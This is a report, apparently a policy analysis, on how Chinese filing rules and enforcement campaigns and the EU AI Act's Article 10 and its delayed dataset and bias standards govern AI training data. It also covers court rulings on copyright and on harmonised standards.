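Local offices now advise applicants as well as examining them. Beijing's regulator guides applicants one-to-one and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by the end of February, over a quarter of the national total. City governments compete on these figures, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the number of filings as an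 achievement. Guidance probably helps smaller companies comply, but an office that wants many filings has less reason to refuse one over a borderline dataset.

### What happens to services that do not file

An AI service that has not been filed risks losing its distribution through app stores. The CAC requires AI apps that are already online to display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use. Xinhua's *First Phase of the Campaign to Rectify AI Application Abuses* (2026) reports that Huawei has added a check of filings and content labels to its app store. An app store can check a filing number in seconds, so this requirement is much easier to enforce than anything in the data standards.

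Regulators also punish unfiled services directly, though the known penalties are mild. TechNode reported that Shanghai authorities penalised three services for failing to meet the registration requirements during the 2025 campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *Cyberspace Administration Releases Recent Typical Enforcement Cases* (2026) reproduces ten cases that the CAC published in September 2026. In one, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models through their APIs, but had not carried out the safety assessment that the Interim Measures require. The local office gave it a warning, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with those responsible.

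### What the enforcement campaigns punished

The CAC runs periodic clean-up campaigns, setting priorities that local offices and platforms carry out. The plan for the 2025 campaign listed "lax management of training corpus" as the third of six problems for the first phase, according to *China Launches Special Campaign*, a summary by the American law firm SLW. The heading covered data that infringes intellectual property or privacy, false content crawled from the internet, data from illegal sources, and companies that had no system for managing their corpus or did not regularly remove illegal material from it. These concerns are close to the duties in Article 7 and the two data standards.

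The results did not mention training data. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* reported that by June 2025 authorities had dealt with over 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and shut down over 3,700 accounts. CGTN, a state broadcaster, described the targets as face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content. The CAC published no breakdown of the 3,500 products, so some could have had problems with their data, but the CGTN report gives no example.

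The 2026 campaign was larger. In its first phase, from April to early July, authorities dealt with over 14,000 AI products, removed over six million items of content and took action against 26,000 accounts. Xinhua lists the main targets as missing filings, weak safety filters, missing labels and data poisoning. The CAC again did not break down the product count by cause.

In the first phase, authorities took down nine "non-compliant" open-source datasets, but the notice does not name them or explain what was wrong. Removing a public dataset is sensible because it affects every developer who would have downloaded it, though it does nothing about models already trained on it.

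Zhejiang's office also ordered companies to fix problems, including some with the safety of their training data. The two fixes Xinhua names were better semantic judgement, presumably in the models' content filters, and frequent regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken anything. Both concern how a system behaves and would not require a company to clean its training data. DeepSeek had added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preprocessing, but the notice attributes this to the company and does not mention an order.

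The second phase dealt mainly with content. Xinhua's *Second Phase of the Campaign to Rectify AI Application Abuses* (2026) reports more than 5.6 million items removed, over 49,000 accounts punished, and more than 2,400 websites and apps dealt with by September. Its seven groups of example cases all concern what people or AI systems published, including fake disaster footage, impersonations of celebrities, and chatbots with pornographic profiles. The notice mentions training data once, in a sentence praising Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots for strictly reviewing the content of their raw training material.

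None of the ten cases from September 2026 is based on a training data failure either. Eight concern hacked websites, malicious software, leaks and the misuse of personal information in ordinary products. In the ninth, authorities took down a Sichuan mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, because it failed to label AI-generated content and skipped its safety assessment. The tenth is the relay service in Jiangsu.

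In one of the eight cases, the local office warned and fined a Chongqing property company that had installed more than ten cameras in its offices and collected over 5,000 customers' face records without their separate consent. GB/T 45654 applies the same consent rule to sensitive information in training data, where a large image corpus could contain millions of faces. An inspector can find cameras by visiting a sales office but needs access to the corpus to find the faces in it.

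Two campaigns and a set of example cases have produced detailed public evidence of enforcement against outputs, missing labels and missing filings, but almost none against training data. Regulators may have punished developers over their data without it appearing in these notices, because the CAC selects its example cases and local offices do not publish everything. Filing may also reveal data problems, which developers would then fix before launch without a penalty.

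### How judges use recommended standards

Chinese judges may not rest a civil judgment on a recommended standard alone. The Supreme People's Court's citation rules limit the legal basis of a judgment to statutes, regulations and judicial interpretations, but judges can draw on other documents in their reasoning. The best-known examples come from privacy law. GB/T 35273, a detailed recommended standard on personal information security, took effect in May 2018, more than three years before China had a comprehensive statute, the Personal Information Protection Law.

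Regulators used GB/T 35273 before it took effect. In January 2018 the CAC summoned the payment company Alipay, which had enrolled users in its credit-scoring service through a pre-ticked box on their annual spending summaries. The CAC told it that its conduct did not fit the spirit of the new standard. Alipay had broken no binding rule in the standard, but it apologised and changed the feature.

In the 2020 WeRead case, the Beijing Internet Court had to decide whether a user's friends list and reading records were personal information. WeRead, Tencent's reading app, had taken the list from the messaging app WeChat and let those friends see what the user was reading. The court used a test that matches an annex to GB/T 35273, under which information is personal if it can identify someone or comes from the activity of a person who is already known. It found that both the list and the records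 met the test and that Tencent had not obtained valid consent. It ordered Tencent to stop and to delete the data, but rejected the user's separate privacy claim.

A voluntary standard can also help a company. In 2015 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ruled for the search company Baidu against a user who objected to advertisements based on her search history. In its reasoning, the court cited a guidance document, GB/Z 28828, which accepted tacit consent for personal information that is not sensitive. Developers could use the training data standards similarly, by arguing that they took reasonable care because their corpus passed every test in GB/T 45652.

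### The Ultraman rulings

The most important Chinese rulings on generative AI and copyright concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee sued two AI platforms. Both courts ruled before GB/T 45654 existed.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The defendant ran a website that produced pictures of Ultraman on request, using another company's model. The court found that the defendant had infringed the licensee's copyright and had not taken reasonable care. It tied three failings to duties in the Interim Measures: the website had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about the risk of infringement, and did not clearly label its images as AI-generated. The court ordered the defendant to stop the infringement, including by blocking more keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan.

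The licensee had also asked the court to make the company delete Ultraman from its training data. The court refused because the company had not trained the model. A court can give this order only to whoever holds the data, and rights holders often do not know who that is. GB/T 45652 would help in principle because developers who follow it must record the source of each sample, but the developers keep those records.

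In the Hangzhou case, decided later that year, users of a platform uploaded pictures to train small add-on models that reproduce a particular character or style. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, because the character Ultraman was famous, the platform earned money from the service, and it should have noticed the Ultraman models and acted. The court ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment.

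In this case too, the licensee asked for the deletion of training data, and the court again did not order it. Its reasoning went further than the Guangzhou court's. According to *AI Dispute Resolution, Part Two* (Ye, Zhao and Lu, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, the court regarded training as extracting patterns from earlier works to help create new ones. Training could therefore count as fair use unless there was evidence that the developer aimed to reproduce a work's original expression, interfered with its normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. The court favoured a "relatively lenient and inclusive" standard for judging the input and training stages.

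Other judges have been less lenient. Shanghai's Jinshan District Court ruled against a defendant who trained and published a model of Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to Ye and colleagues, the court found infringement in the collection of the images as well as in the training, publication and use of the model. The facts help to explain the difference, since the Medusa model existed to reproduce a single character, whereas a large pre-training corpus may contain that character among billions of other images. A vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court suggested in 2025 that courts should favour access to data during pre-training and protect rights more strongly once a system produces and distributes content, but no statute adopts this approach.

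On paper, the standards are stricter than courts might be. Ye and colleagues observe that GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652 generally require authorisation for each kind of source, even though a court might excuse the same training as fair use. They advise developers to check their data against the standards while the law remains unsettled. A developer could therefore win a copyright suit over data that a strict assessor would have rejected during filing.

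Following GB/T 45652 creates better evidence for regulators, but also clearer evidence of copying for copyright plaintiffs. The standard assumes a stored corpus with a record of origin for each item, from which assessors can draw thousands of samples. Ye and colleagues argue that a developer who crawls works into a database and stores it on disk makes a copy under Chinese copyright law, whereas one who loads works into memory only briefly and then deletes them does not. A cautious lawyer might advise a client to delete the corpus soon after the assessment, which would leave later inspectors with only the records.

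Damages are also low in the Ultraman cases, at 10,000 and 30,000 yuan. Claims under unfair competition law can bring much larger awards. Ye and colleagues cite a Shenzhen judgment that awarded 19.5 million yuan against a company that had scraped a platform's simulated share trading data and used it to offer a competing service. The court asked whether the company had taken a competitor's data to replace that competitor's service, which the training data standards do not address.

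### Does filing make the standards mandatory?

The standards are very nearly binding for public chatbots. A developer could try to justify a different method in its safety assessment, but it would need officials to approve something unfamiliar while its competitors launched.

CSET doubted how far developers comply with the standards, but compliance probably varies by requirement. Officials can easily check the documents that applicants submit, such as annotation rules and keyword lists, so developers probably produce these. Officials can also test a chatbot's answers. They can verify the share of bad material in a corpus only by sampling it, and there is no public sign that they do so routinely. CSET's doubt therefore seems most justified for the sampling tests and least for the paperwork and outputs.

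Developers also file mainly at launch but keep retraining their models afterward. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service, out of more than 1,100 that had filed by the end of August. Developers may be filing new versions as new services, or officials may not require an update after each round of training. If officials don't require updates, a corpus that passed in January could change a good deal by December without anyone checking it again.

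China enforces its content labelling rules more firmly than its training data standards. GB 45438, the standard for labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory and took effect in September 2025, two months before the recommended standards on training data. Authorities have since regularly targeted missing labels in their campaigns, and took down the Sichuan mini-program partly for that reason. Labels are also easier to check, since anyone can look at a picture or read its metadata, so making the data standards mandatory would not by itself produce the same results. The government could still make them mandatory through a future AI law. According to Merits & Tree, China's main planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on that law.

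## The missing European standard for datasets in high-risk AI

The European Union has a binding duty on training data but no finished test for it, whereas China has numerical tests that no law directly obliges developers to pass. From 2 December 2027, Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of most high-risk AI systems to meet quality criteria for their data. Providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, have until 2 August 2028. The standards committee JTC 21 is still drafting prEN 18284, the dataset standard meant to support Article 10 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

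### What Article 10 asks for

Article 10 covers training data, validation data (which developers use to choose between versions of a model) and testing data (which they use to measure the final version). Every quality it lists depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines. A provider can make its data easier to defend by narrowing that purpose, for instance by selling a hiring tool only for warehouse jobs, though it gives up the rest of the market.

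Each of the main phrases has a part that a checker can measure and a part that needs judgement.

| Phrase or duty | What a checker can measure | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "relevant" | How much each field improves predictions | Whether to use a field that also reveals, say, ethnicity |
| "sufficiently representative" | Each group's share and number of records | Which groups and population to compare, and what gap is tolerable |
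| "free of errors", to the best extent possible | The error rate in a rechecked sample | How much effort the provider owes |
| "complete", to the best extent possible | The share of missing values | Whether the data omits a factor or a group that matters |
| Fit with the place and setting of use | Where and when the records originated | Whether a difference in setting matters |
| Examination for bias | Gaps in selection and error rates between groups | Which gaps are unfair or unlawful |
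| "strictly necessary" use of sensitive data | Access logs, deletion dates, written reasons | Whether other data would have worked well enough |

Representativeness is harder to measure than the Spanish hiring example suggests, because a group can have the right share of the data and still be too small to test. Suppose a provider tests its system on 5,000 applications, and one ethnic minority makes up 1 per cent of applicants. A proportional sample contains 50 of its members. If the system misjudges 10 per cent of them, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 2 and 18 per cent. Collecting 1,000 records from the group would cut the margin to about 2 points, but the group would then make up 17 per cent of the test data. Article 10 does not specify whether "sufficiently representative" means matching shares or enough records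 for each group. A standard could sensibly require enough records in the testing data and allow providers to reweight the results.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be free of errors and complete, and Parliament and the Council later added "to the best extent possible". A provider can estimate its error rate by having someone recheck a random sample. If 30 of 1,000 records are wrong, the rate is about 3 per cent, give or take one point. But an inspector cannot measure how much the provider should have spent to reduce it to 2 per cent.

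Some records are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If a manager gives a good employee a poor rating out of dislike, the data accurately records the manager's opinion but is wrong as a measure of the employee's work. Article 10 helps a little, because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, and an inspector can at least hold them to that statement.

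The bias rules depend most on value judgements. Providers must look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A system that makes no mistakes selects 50 and 30 people, so the second group's selection rate is 60 per cent of the first's. If the provider equalises the rates at 40 per cent, the system must reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. A standard can define both accuracy and equal selection rates precisely, but choosing between them is a question for discrimination law, under which an employer may defend unequal results by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

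### Sensitive data and "strictly necessary"

The rule that lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias used to be in Article 10. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The new article has applied since July 2026, well before the duty to look for bias takes effect.

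Meeting most of the six conditions in Article 4a leaves evidence that an auditor can check, such as pseudonymised records, a log of who had access, and proof of deletion. It is harder to check the condition that the provider cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

JTC 21 left this rule out of its drafts. James Davenport of the University of Bath, the convenor of its data working group, explained why in a set of slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). He pointed out that the rule is a conditional permission that requires nothing of providers, and that the committee had little earlier work to build on and lacked specific knowledge. He also asked how anyone could standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary", and said that help would be welcome.

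A standard could probably still set a procedure. The provider would first test for bias on anonymised data, and could use sensitive records only if the result was too imprecise to reveal a gap of a given size. Somebody would have to choose that size, but two auditors could then reach the same verdict. Another condition would complicate their work because it bars "other parties" from accessing the sensitive records, which, read literally, includes an auditor the provider hires.

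### What the dataset standard would cover

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a page from a project that supports European standards experts, prEN 18284 sets requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets for any AI technology. It also defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, four qualities that Article 10 names or closely paraphrases. The scope given on that page mentions no thresholds, so the standard may, like the ISO data quality standards, supply measures without them.

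Davenport's slides list the clauses of the draft as it stood on 25 June 2025. They follow a dataset through its life:

- Clause 6 covers governance, including planning before collection starts and the link to the provider's quality management system.
- Clauses 7 and 8 set methods for raw data and for annotations, such as labels.
- Clause 9 covers the release of a dataset, using vocabulary from an ISO standard on transparency.
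- Clause 10 covers maintenance, up to and including a dataset's retirement.
- Clause 11 covers the use of datasets in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data.

Semantic independence presumably means that the testing data should not repeat the training data in another form, such as a second X-ray of the same patient or a translation of the same text. Such copies can inflate a system's measured accuracy. If a system is right on 99 per cent of near-copies and 80 per cent of other items, and near-copies make up 30 per cent of the test set, the provider will report an accuracy of almost 86 per cent. An auditor could catch this by searching for duplicates and for people who appear in both sets.

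The draft refers readers to JTC 21's cybersecurity standard for poisoned data and labels, and to the bias standard, prEN 18283, for removing bias. Neither standard is finished, so publishing prEN 18284 alone would leave gaps on these difficult points. Davenport also noted that the group could not easily borrow from the committee that writes general cybersecurity standards, because the AI Act covers some systems that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not.

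### The bias and quality management standards

An auditor applying the bias standard would ask which groups the provider compared, which measures it used and what it did about the gaps it found. The June 2025 draft had clauses on assessing bias in datasets, reducing it in raw data and annotations, and limiting the effects of any that remains. Davenport again wrote "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias, so the part auditors would rely on most was among the least settled.

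The scope of prEN 18283 also ties bias partly to the provider's own intentions. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits for JTC 21, describes the standard's subject as bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications and within the framework of the AI Act. A specification gives auditors a fixed point of comparison, but it is a weak safeguard if the provider writes the bias into it. For example, a provider could specify that its hiring tool should prefer recent graduates, which would disadvantage older applicants. Discrimination law would still apply, but conformity with the standard might not reveal the problem.

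EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only one of the three that JTC 21 has finished. It changes rather little for training data, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced when it appeared that "this standard changes everything". It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for, among other things, collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data. An auditor would check these procedures rather than the data. Data management took up less than one page of more than fifty in the October 2025 draft, according to the contents list on CEN's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

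The legal effect of EN 18286 is also slightly unclear. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The amending law added a sentence to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, but did not rewrite the original rule. Either way, a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its data meets Article 10.

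### Missed dates and the postponement

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. Work on the data standards started late. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of the dataset standard to September 2024, less than eight months before the deadline. Work on the bias standard began in November.

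In the month of the deadline, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) still forecast that drafts would reach public consultation one after another over the summer, and warned of delays. The Commission then issued a revised request with a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. By September 2025 even that deadline looked optimistic, as JTC 21's secretariat projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026 in a presentation to national officials (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

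CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures in October 2025. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, where national standards bodies consult, comment and vote. If that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the second, formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

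The draft of EN 18286, the first to go through enquiry after this decision, failed. National bodies submitted 1,288 comments on it, and too few supported it, whether counted by country or weighted by population. JTC 21 revised the text, the national bodies approved it in a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

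No standard that supports Article 10 has reached that point. JTC 21's data group met in Delft for three days in January 2026 to go through the dataset and bias drafts, and aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June for review before the enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, still showed both as under development in July. DIN now lists an English draft of the bias standard dated November 2026, which suggests that its enquiry has begun. In August, DIN's page for the dataset standard still showed a planned number but no draft.

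By then the legislators had postponed the high-risk rules. They cited late standards in the preamble to the amending law, but also late guidance, late common specifications and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates, so Article 10 will apply from December 2027 whether or not the dataset standard exists.

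The European dataset standard may well not exist when the rules for high-risk AI start to apply. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the enquiry on the dataset standard would have to open by the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the rules apply. A positive first vote would save a few months, while another failed vote would use up the remaining time.

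### What happens without a standard

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a substitute for the missing standard. These are technical requirements that the Commission writes itself, in consultation with experts, and passes as an implementing act. Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would from a harmonised standard. Providers that choose another method must show that it is at least as good, which makes common specifications somewhat more forceful than a standard. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

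The Commission can use this power only if the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate standard, and if it does not expect to cite a suitable one within a reasonable period. The August 2026 deadline for datasets has passed, but whether a standard can still be expected within a reasonable period is open to argument while JTC 21 keeps working on it. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would explain how it interprets Article 10 but would not create a presumption of conformity.

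Without a finished standard, the provider interprets Article 10 itself. For every listed high-risk use except biometrics, including hiring, credit scoring and education, it also checks its own compliance through a procedure the Act calls internal control. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can start selling. Nobody outside the company has to look at the data before launch. A finished standard would not change that, but it would give a later inspector something to compare the provider's work with.

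The missing standard leads to stricter checks for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Providers of these systems may assess them through internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. The notified body gets access to the datasets, and if the training data falls short, the provider must retrain the model before applying again. The amending law sets a similar condition for makers of regulated products who want to do their own assessment, and requires the standards to cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data. Without a standard, a notified body would still have to decide what "sufficiently representative" means, and two bodies might well disagree.

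The postponement also benefits products already on sale, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a system first sold before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling copies of the same model. If the Spanish company launches its hiring tool in November 2027, it could sell the tool for years with 6 per cent of its records from women over 50. The law does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a change of design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

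### How practitioners manage now

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* provides some evidence of what inspectors would find. It reports on interviews with 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data, mostly as data scientists and engineers in fields such as banking, transport, retail and health. The other four did legal and compliance work in auditing. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the person's own experience of data quality problems, as well as three hypothetical situations: a model that performs worse for some groups, a promising dataset of unclear origin, and an approaching audit.

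Several participants said bias fixes rarely came with clear acceptance criteria. One engineer wanted to correct a model while the business wanted to deploy it, and called the outcome "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Teams mostly tested for bias with improvised scripts, and no participant reported a unified set of tools that would satisfy Article 10.

Asked about the dataset of unclear origin, some participants said they would block it until someone had established how it was collected and on what legal basis. Others admitted that they sometimes give in to pressure to deliver, and one said the team might experiment with it to see whether it helped.

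In the audit scenario, participants could show recent tests but not a continuous history from collection to deployment. One, a data scientist at a bank, joked that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. The same person spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report. Several participants also said that when someone asks a company to delete their data, traces remain in derived features and old training sets.

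A dataset standard would help with some of these problems. Participants asked for checklists, templates and a plain explanation of what regulators expect, and a clause on which records to keep would supply much of that. Acceptance criteria for bias would also help, if JTC 21 can agree on any. Other problems are organisational. One participant described data and legal teams each assuming that the other was reviewing a procedure. EN 18286 might reduce this confusion because it requires providers to assign responsibilities.

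The study is small, and its sample leans towards large companies. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and events and could not check their answers against internal systems. They also chose people with some experience of regulated work, so other companies may well be less prepared. Even in this group, awareness of the AI Act was less consistent than awareness of the GDPR.

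### Whether the delay was avoidable

Critics object to how JTC 21 works as well as to its speed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the transparency and inclusiveness of the work. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission's lack of transparency* reports one of the group's objections, that standards bodies need not publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission. After an inquiry, the Ombudsman wrote to the Commission in 2026 that the Commission's reply had clarified how it monitors the work, but that important issues remained. Drafts are confidential until the public enquiry, so outsiders learn what companies have proposed only once the text is nearly complete, if they learn it at all. The October 2025 measures then gave the most delayed drafts to an even smaller group.

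In its defence, the secretariat says that these standards are complex and the first of their kind, that agreement among participants from more than 20 countries takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The 1,288 comments on EN 18286 support this, since it is a management standard, a familiar type of document that should have been among the easier ones to draft. Bias raises harder questions, and it is debatable whether a standards committee should answer them. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies in the AI Act, discusses the limits of standardisation in terms of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

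As with China's standards, the public record does not show who asked for what, so the charge that industry controls the process is hard to test. But the failed vote on EN 18286 shows that national bodies were willing to reject a text the committee had put forward under heavy time pressure.

The need for consensus explains the delay over bias measures much better than the delay over records. Rules on logging where data came from, keeping versions and writing labelling instructions involve few value judgements, and practitioners are already asking for them. JTC 21 could publish those clauses first and leave the contested metrics for a second part. It has done something similar before. In February 2026 a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and by July the committee had split it into three.

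## What a harmonised standard does in the EU's courts

No court has ruled on a harmonised standard for AI datasets, because the Commission has not yet cited one. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national judges, has ruled on standards for crushed stone, cigarettes and toys. Much of its reasoning would also apply to a dispute about training data.

### The presumption of conformity as a rule of evidence

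If a market surveillance authority doubts that a provider's data is "sufficiently representative" and there is a cited standard, the provider only has to show that it followed the standard. The authority then has to prove that the data falls short anyway. If no standard has been cited, the provider has to defend every choice it made, including which groups it compared, which population it compared them with and how large a gap it accepted.

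The authority can defeat the presumption most easily by showing that the provider did not follow the standard, for instance because it never made a comparison the standard requires. The provider would then have to prove compliance with Article 10 another way. The presumption also would not cover the rule on sensitive data, which JTC 21 left out of its drafts, so a provider would still have to show that its use of ethnicity records is "strictly necessary".

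Proving that a provider followed the standard but still broke the law is much harder. The authority would need evidence from the records or from the system's results. If the authority cannot prove a breach, Article 82 of the AI Act still lets it order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

A provider that ignores the standard loses only the presumption of conformity, but this can be expensive. The CJEU's 2012 Fra.bo ruling concerned a private German body that certified pipe fittings. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and makers without a certificate could hardly sell theirs. Providers of AI systems might face similar pressure if their customers come to expect the standard. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the future of European standardisation, overstates this ruling on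 a private certifier by reading it as a finding that harmonised standards are mandatory in practice.

### James Elliott and the cracked youth centre

The leading case is the CJEU's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard, the national version of a harmonised European one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture, and the builder sued.

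The CJEU held that it could interpret the harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it and nobody had to follow it, but it had legal effects once the Commission had cited it. The builder's claim nevertheless depended on Irish law. The CJEU held that the Irish judges did not have to use the standard's test methods to decide whether the stone met the contract. It also held that the presumption that the stone was fit for use, which existed to let products circulate in the EU, did not bind the judges in deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality.

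A Spanish judge could therefore ask the CJEU what a dataset standard's clause on representativeness means, and courts in every member state would have to follow the answer. That would help different checkers reach the same verdict, though slowly, since the CJEU took 22 months to answer the Irish questions. A bank whose contract requires a supplier's dataset to meet the standard could also probably prove a defect by recounting the records using its own method.

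Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the phrase "part of Union law" relates only to the CJEU's power to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, saw the ruling as opening the way for European courts to become more involved in standardisation. Later cases support Cuccuru's view, because the CJEU has since relied on the legal effects of standards to decide who may read those standards.

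### Standards behind a paywall

National standards bodies usually sell their standards, so people may not have seen the text a company relies on. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, along with 14 other organisations, asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the EU's limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke. The directive that set the limits also required manufacturers to measure emissions by ISO methods. The foundation objected that smokers partly cover the ventilation holes in cigarette filters, which the ISO machine leaves open, and so inhale more than the machine measures.

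According to *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the ISO method was valid and bound the manufacturers, but it did not bind the general public because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal. The Rotterdam court then refused to apply the method against the foundation and found it inconsistent with the directive.

In the toy case, two campaign groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The CJEU overturned that ruling in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

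The cigarette dispute returned to the CJEU on appeal, and in April 2026 the judges held that people who have had access to the official ISO standards cannot demand a different measuring method merely because the EU did not publish them (CJEU, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). They also ruled that access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it leaves copyright protection untouched. Some standards bodies will need new income. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards* reports that Slovenia now partly funds its standards institute from taxes so the public can read harmonised standards free of charge.

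Anyone affected by an AI system should therefore be able to read the dataset standard once the European Commission has cited it. The Commission maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no equivalent right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. A rejected applicant could learn what gap the standard allows, but perhaps not why the committee chose it.

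The cigarette rulings are also a limited guide to the AI Act, because the tobacco directive prescribes the ISO methods, whereas the AI Act lets providers prove compliance by other means. Even someone who has read the standard could therefore probably use a different measure to argue that a dataset is unrepresentative and rebut the presumption.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose that in 2029 a woman of 54 applies for a job at a chain of shops in Spain. The chain rejects her after the fictional hiring tool ranks her near the bottom. She suspects that the tool learned from too few women of her age. The provider has not changed its training data, in which women over 50 have a ratio of 0.4 (their share of the records divided by their share of applicants).

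The provider followed a dataset standard that the Commission has cited. In this example, the standard requires providers to take the comparison population from official labour statistics, calculate the ratio for each group, and record a reason for any shortfall, but it sets no minimum ratio. The provider recorded that older applicants' records were too expensive to buy.

The standard specifies which population to use. If the provider had used its clients' past applicants, it would not have followed the standard and would get no presumption. The standard also specifies how to calculate the ratio and which records to keep, but not whether 0.4 is good enough. The provider would argue that it took every required step and so gets the presumption for Article 10 as a whole. The authority could reply that a standard without a pass mark covers how to measure representativeness but not how much is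 sufficient. Which argument succeeds would depend partly on the standard's annex, which lists the legal requirements its clauses cover. If the standard required a ratio of 0.8, the provider could not claim to have followed it with this data.

The standard also leaves open whether anyone discriminated against her. The AI Act lets her complain to the market surveillance authority but gives her no claim for damages, so for compensation she would sue the chain under equality law. Under EU equality law, if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. By analogy with *James Elliott*, the provider's presumption of conformity should not bind the judge in her case, though no court has decided the point.

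Her main difficulty would be getting the evidence.

| Evidence | How she could get it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's declaration of conformity and instructions for use | The public EU database of high-risk systems | Which standards the provider applied, and perhaps the tool's accuracy for different groups |
| The standard | Free access under the CJEU's rulings | What the provider should have done |
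| Her own data and an explanation of the decision | Requests to the chain under the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act | What counted against her |
| The tool's parameters and rules | The works council, which Spanish law entitles to this information | Which factors the tool uses |
| Results for all applicants | The chain, if a court orders it | Whether the tool rejects older women more often |
| The training data and technical documentation | The authority, which can inspect both but need not show them to her | The ratio of 0.4 and the provider's reason for accepting it |

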